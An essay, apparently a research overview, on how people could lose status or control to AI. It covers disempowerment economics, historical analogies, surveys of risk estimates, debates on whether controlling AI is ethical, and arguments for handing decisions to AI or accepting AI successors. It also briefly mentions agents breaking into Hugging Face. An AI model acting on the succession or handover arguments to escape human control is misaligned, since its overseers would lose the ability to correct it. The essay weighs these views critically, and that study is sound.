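|---|---|---|
| Economy | People stay wealthy but decide less and less of what the economy does | People can't afford land, energy or other necessities |
| Culture | Human art flourishes but becomes marginal | People can't understand most culture, or it harms them |
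| State | Services improve but citizens have little say | The state ignores or suppresses people, under laws they can't follow |

They think relative disempowerment could become absolute. AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, as in the example at the start, or companies might stop making things for customers who account for very little of their sales. Barnett's own model of wages includes the same danger, with machines pushing up the price of land until a worker can't earn enough to eat, but he expects other income to fill the gap.

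The line between relative and absolute disempowerment is less clear in politics than in the table. Kulveit and colleagues count it as relative disempowerment when citizens live safely under an automated police force that can stop any protest before it starts. But those citizens have lost power in absolute terms, even if each of them is richer, because they can no longer bring down a government.

Barnett is right that a smaller share of income need not hurt anyone. Whether it does will depend largely on whether people keep their property and votes once nobody needs their work.

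### Do rights last when nobody needs their owners?

British aristocrats are the best example in support of Barnett's argument. A few thousand of them still owned most of Britain's land in the 1870s. Cheap American grain then cut their rents, and in 1911 Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to veto most laws. Many families sold their estates, but few had them confiscated, and the Duke of Westminster's family still owns a large part of central London.

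*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a 2024 essay, argues that owning nearly everything at the start does not guarantee keeping a large share, and gives aristocrats as an example. They owned land, but the new fortunes came from factories and railways, often built by people who had started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Today's investors would have a similar problem, since an index fund holds established companies and misses most start-ups. If people's wealth grew by 5% a year and total wealth by 10%, their wealth would double in about 14 years, and their share of the total would roughly halve in 15.

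One reader of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* replied that this would change if AI systems reliably served their owners, as if most industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching the aristocrats who held most of the capital. This is a good reply, but it applies only to people who own capital. Another reader listed elites who fared much worse than the British, including the French royal family and Native American chiefs. The Russian nobility is another example, since the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of large estates without compensation in 1917.

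The history of the Cherokee shows that rights can fail to protect people even when a court upholds them. British colonists had traded with the Cherokee for deerskins, and in 1814 Cherokee soldiers fought beside Andrew Jackson against a faction of the Creek nation. By the late 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper, and treaties with the United States recognised their land. But settlers in Georgia no longer needed them as allies or trading partners, and wanted the land for cotton and gold. Jackson, by then president, signed a law for their removal in 1830. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the ruling did little to protect them. The government got a small faction to sign the land away, and in 1838 soldiers began driving most of the Cherokee west, a removal in which perhaps 4,000 people died.

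Kulveit and colleagues give Indigenous peoples in North America today as an example of relative cultural disempowerment. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence within modern states. The Cherokee reached that position through a terrible absolute loss.

Several things protected the aristocrats but not the Cherokee. Factory owners could get rich without taking anyone's estate, while settlers wanted the land the Cherokee lived on. Aristocrats also sat in Parliament, and the Cherokee had no vote in Georgia or in Congress. The settlers relied on property law, and their own titles stayed secure while the government took the Cherokee's land. This gives reason to doubt some people's hope that AI systems or their owners would respect everyone's property because they relied on the same laws for their own.

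By these tests, people's prospects are mixed. Machines would compete with them for land and energy, as settlers competed with the Cherokee for land. But people start with control of the votes, the courts and the armies, which the Cherokee never had in the United States. Barnett and colleagues point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens live very comfortably on the proceeds. Qataris can do this because they control the state and can deport the migrants. If people lost control of the machines, or of the governments that ran them, their position would be closer to the migrants'.

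Barnett and colleagues also argue that rich countries have spent more and more on people who don't work, and that the wealthy would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they had the power to. The trend is real, but it occurred while the wealthy needed other people as workers, customers and soldiers. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AI companies could gain "overwhelming political power".

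Barnett and colleagues admit that people who own almost nothing might starve, but they consider the risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies. Only about one person in six lives in a high-income country. A woman who sews shirts in Dhaka could lose her job to machines in Texas, and she has no shares in the company that owns the machines and no vote in the country that taxes the company.

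## Which loss matters more, and is human control always worth keeping?

The machines in Texas could put the woman in Dhaka out of work while doing exactly what their owners wanted. If nobody could correct the machines, she might lose far more than her job, and so might the owners. To compare losing status with losing control, it helps to see that either can happen alone. In this table, status means rank in ability, and control means people's ability to steer their own future:

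| | People have control | People have lost control |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines are less able than people** | A world of calculators and satnavs | People depend on crude systems that they can't correct or replace |
| **Machines are more able than people** | Turing's humbled species, which can still turn off the power | A superintelligence takes over |

Crude systems are the least familiar of these threats. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose some control to AI "far below the level of superintelligence", and that this has been possible for a long time. Sienicki and Sienicki also expect trouble from limited systems if people use them on a large scale or let them affect important decisions.

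Ordinary software has already caused small losses of this kind. In April 2020 New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's 40-year-old computers couldn't handle a surge in unemployment claims. For a while, officials couldn't reliably pay people as they wanted to, even though none of them thought the computers were cleverer than themselves. A country could lose much more if it ran its food supply and army on such systems and had nobody left who could repair them.

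### Five ways to compare them

Political influence is itself a part of control, so the clearest comparison is between control and rank in ability:

| | Losing rank in ability | Losing control of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From hurt pride to the loss of a life's purpose | From late payments to extinction |
| Reversibility | The rank is probably gone for good, but people may stop minding | Easy to reverse if small, perhaps impossible if complete |
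| Likelihood | Close to certain if machines keep improving | Estimates run from almost zero to above 90% |
| Timing | Under way in chess, Go and mathematics | Small losses already, a complete one years away if it comes |
| Who bears it | Mainly the best in each field and those training to join them | Nearly everybody, including people not yet born |

Losing control and losing standing each vary so much in severity that neither is always worse. New Jersey's officials lost some control for a few weeks, while Hugo Duminil-Copin wept over the whole of his field. Most people would rather be in the officials' position. The disagreement is about the worst cases, where losing control is more severe and harder to reverse than losing standing.

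Toby Ord, in the Nautilus extract, writes that ceding the top rank alone "might not be too much cause for concern", because there are many ways people might hope to keep control. People who have control can also repair some of their other losses. A government could pay students to stay in mathematics if they were abandoning it, or tax the owners of the machines if wages collapsed, but neither would be possible if people had lost control for good.

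People in control still can't repair everything, though, since nobody can unprove a theorem. Rank also helps people recover control. New Jersey could hope to fix its computers because programmers still surpassed them in understanding. People who had fallen far behind their machines might not find the fault.

Ord adds that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one. A rough way to weigh the two losses is:

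expected harm = chance × harm per year × number of years

Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether losing status or losing control matters more, because only one of them counts future generations. As an invented example, suppose that losing status is certain and does 1 unit of harm a year for 50 years, until people get used to it, which makes 50 units. Losing control has a 5% chance and would do 10 units of harm a year for 500 years, which makes an expected harm of 250 units. If the chance were 1%, the two losses would be equal. But at 5%, somebody who counted only the next 50 years would get 25 units for losing control, and would conclude that losing status matters more.

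The best argument for putting the loss of status first is that it requires fewer assumptions. Carlsmith's case for a permanent loss of power needs six premises, whereas people will lose their rank if machines just keep getting better. The loss of status also raises practical questions whether or not a takeover ever comes, such as what a professor should tell next year's doctoral students.

A loss doesn't matter more just because it has already started. Faulty wiring matters more than a dripping tap, even if the wiring never causes a fire. But people can study a loss that is already happening and see whether their remedies work.

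Someone who mainly fears losing control could welcome a superintelligence that reliably obeyed people, but someone who mainly fears losing rank would have to oppose it, and alignment research would not help them. Both could support the limits that Altman and Brockman propose on how far AI may surpass people.

### Does one loss lead to the other?

If losing rank always led to losing control, nobody would need to choose which loss matters more. Ngo's "second species" argument implies something like this, and a shrinking share of wealth can also become an absolute loss. Losing rank can also lead to losing control less visibly, when people stop questioning a machine because they believe it knows better.

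Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in a small 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists, who each classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced dropped from 82% to about 45%. The suggestions were wrong in those cases, so the radiologists' belief in the machine's ability misled them. People could therefore defer to a machine too early, and well-trained people could perhaps resist a machine that deserved their deference.

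Armies are a useful test of whether superior strength brings control. Almost any army could overpower its own government. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Yet in most years most armies don't attempt a coup, and many countries have gone generations without one. Costa Rica removed most of the danger by abolishing its army after a civil war in 1948, and no coup has brought down a government there since.

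Superior strength makes a loss of control possible, but whether it happens depends heavily on loyalties and institutions. Soldiers have families among the people they would have to rule, a restraint that machines would lack. So losing rank to machines makes losing control more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and people could weaken this link further by training staff to disagree with machines or by declining to build some of them.

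The link from losing control to losing standing is even weaker. People who lost control would lose influence by definition, but they could still be cleverer than the systems they depended on.

### What people say they fear

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed surveys from 4,260 people and sorted the written answers into categories, including these:

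| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% |
| Too little human oversight of decisions | 1.9% |
| Loss of creativity | 1.0% |
| Disempowerment, including loss of meaning | 1.0% |

Control, oversight and existential risk together accounted for at most 9.3% of answers, and jobs, skills and creativity for at most 10.4%. These are upper limits because some answers fit more than one category. By this measure, researchers worried about the two groups of losses almost equally, and much more about what people would do with AI. The development of superintelligent or sentient systems, the category closest to machines outranking people, accounted for 2.0%.

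Someone can think that a disaster is fairly likely and still worry more about something else. Many drivers would name traffic as their main worry, though they know that crashes kill people. So the researchers' answers may not support O'Donovan and colleagues' inference that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology. The answers also date from June and July 2024, long before agents broke into Hugging Face, and the response rate was 7.6%. Of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the others.

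The best-known figure is older still and comes from autumn 2023, when AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very large numbers.

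Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already expected doom. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate its methods. Even if the method was sound, the question combines extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how many respondents expected people to survive without power.

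The answer depends heavily on whom you ask. The audience at a public Harvard event gave an average of 50.5% in answer to a slightly different question, but they had chosen to attend. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without saying by when. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These estimates cover different periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

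*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models, and almost all of their answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The models probably learned this from human writing, including earlier surveys, so their agreement adds almost no new evidence.

People who work on national security are worried about losing control of AI. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 of them, including officials, military officers and academics. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that they were very confident AI would operate outside human control within ten years. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* adds that 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American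 leadership in AI. The respondents answered before the 2026 hacking incidents became public, so the figure might be higher now.

Many Americans worry that AI will weaken people's abilities. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, and 53% expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% expected it to help. Half thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In an earlier Pew survey, from August 2024, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts.

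Britain's official statisticians found in 2023 that 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compare this with 9% of the researchers they surveyed. Both groups most often named disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime as harms. The public's next most common concern was worse customer service.

None of these pollsters asked people to choose between losing rank and losing control. The public's fears about creativity and relationships are fears of becoming less able than before. That is an absolute loss, which people could suffer even if machines never overtook them.

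### When control means controlling somebody

Almost everybody in this debate assumes that human control is good. The philosopher Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, argues that whether control is good depends on who is controlling whom. Many philosophers value self-control for its own sake, but most people think it is wrong to control another adult completely, even if the controller is kind.

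Nyholm thinks some control over AI is a form of self-control. If a hospital pursues its goals with an AI system, the system extends what the hospital does, and losing control of it is rather like losing control of a car after drinking. But if an AI system were a person, people would face what he calls a "control dilemma", because it might be unsafe to let the system go and wrong to keep controlling it.

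Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours. He worries more about what a very humanlike robot would represent, since a lifelike servant that can never refuse looks like a slave. He would not build such robots without a very strong reason, or else he would control them in a way that shows some distaste for doing so. This concern applies less clearly to a program that routes parcels, though a chatbot with a name and a personality may also represent a person.

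Vacek replied in 2023 that people should want considerable control over AI rather than complete control. Considerable control over other people is often fine. For example, employers direct staff, teachers direct pupils, and parents stop small children from running into the road.

Vacek's examples are a good answer to the idea that controlling others is always wrong, but they don't justify everything companies now do to AI systems. An employee can resign and a child grows up, while a company can copy, retrain or delete a model whenever it likes. If a model were a person, they would support much more limited powers over it.

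Danger can justify confining someone who has done nothing wrong. Officials may quarantine a person with a deadly infection for as long as the danger lasts. People could defend containing a dangerous machine in the same way, even if the machine were a person. The defence would be weaker if they had built the machine knowing that they would have to lock it up.

Pope Leo XIV denies that AI can be wronged. In his address of 30 October 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he told scientists that machines are tools, not persons, and, quoting his encyclical, that they have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims "to confront a faceless entity" (translation from Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding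 AI’s development*).

The warning about responsibility is strong whether or not machines can feel. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. If such a robot broke a pedestrian's leg and had no money, the pedestrian would win her case but collect nothing, unless the law also required insurance or kept the owner liable.

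But the law can protect a being without making it responsible for damage. In many countries, torturing a dog is a crime, and the owner may still have to pay if the dog bites someone. If machines could suffer, governments could likewise forbid cruelty to them and keep their makers liable. The Pope's practical argument therefore counts against the kind of legal personhood the Parliament had in mind, but much less against other rights. His claim that machines feel nothing may well be true of today's systems, but scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so the claim is a weaker basis for a permanent rule.

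Humanity's control of its own future is closer to self-control than to slavery, but it has always included control over others. People kill about 80 billion land animals a year for food, and a defence of human control based only on its benefits to people leaves out these animals.

### Handing over on purpose

Tom Davidson thinks people might be right to hand many of their decisions to AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that well-aligned AI could do better in all three respects. He says refusing to hand over control to such AI could be "a grave mistake", and compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He suggests that people might even gain effective control by handing decisions over.

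Governments already do something similar. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates. Ministers still choose the inflation target, and Parliament can take the power back. In Chin and colleagues' terms, people set the goal and leave a more competent body to achieve it. Handing over the choice of goals, or giving up the right to take decisions back, would be a much bigger step.

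Whether that step is worth taking depends on how sure people are that the AI is aligned. Let q be the chance that it is, G the gain if it is, and D the damage if it isn't. Handing over has a positive expected value when:

qG > (1 − q)D

If G is 10 and D is 1,000, people need to be more than 99% sure. If they can take control back quickly, D might be only 20, and they need to be more than two-thirds sure. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people need far better evidence for an irreversible handover than for a reversible one. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from misalignment, so it is hard to see how anyone could justify 99% confidence today. Davidson's claim is conditional on alignment, so this doesn't refute him, but people can't act on his argument safely until they can check whether the AI is aligned.

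Some people would refuse even a wiser ruler. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, campaigned under the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity." Many people would agree, even if they didn't expect to govern better than anyone else. Davidson could reply that an aligned AI would respect that wish and hand decisions back, in which case the best AI ruler might make few decisions itself.

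Waiting for better evidence would also lead to deaths if an aligned AI could prevent wars or cure diseases sooner. This is a good reason to begin by giving AI control over decisions that people can reverse.

### Welcoming a successor

Davidson wants AI to serve people well, but others would accept AI that replaced people. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that humanity has no single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. He concluded that AI or technologically enhanced people will inevitably succeed us, and suggested that we could think of them as our offspring and be proud of them.

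The last step of Sutton's argument relies on the disputed claim that intelligence brings power. Even if every step is right, the steps are only predictions of what will happen. Everyone will die, but that is no reason to welcome an early death. Sutton needs a separate argument that AI successors would be good, and pride in one's offspring usually depends on how they turn out.

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about AI, sets such a condition. He hopes for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious, for example, and able to keep developing new kinds of value. He doubts that the present race between companies will produce one, so he favours international coordination. He and people who fear extinction can therefore support some of the same policies.

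The economist Robin Hanson also challenges the idea that only human successors would be acceptable. He argues that our biological descendants will differ greatly from us too, and that we will not control them either. He concludes that much of the fear of AI is really a fear of the future. A Roman senator might have been appalled by a society without slaves, but few people now think the Romans' descendants should have kept his values.

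Hanson is right that nobody can fix humanity's values forever, and that keeping people in control is different from keeping our own opinions in control. But his comparison leaves out how the change happened. The Roman senator's descendants inherited much of his culture, argued with their parents, and took over as older people died naturally. Machines could replace living people who had never agreed to it. We also don't know whether any machine could enjoy its life, as the Romans' descendants could. If the successors felt nothing, they might fill the universe with activity that did nobody any good.

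People may also come to believe in succession because it suits them, as they do in Davidson's imagined story of gradual disempowerment. This doesn't show that Sutton or Faggella is wrong, but people who would profit from a handover should distrust their own sense that it is noble.

Someone who can't decide between these views has a reason to favor keeping human control for now. People who keep control can still hand it over later, to a successor they have had time to get to know, but if they give it up they may not be able to get it back. The exception is if machines can already suffer, because the delay would then harm them.
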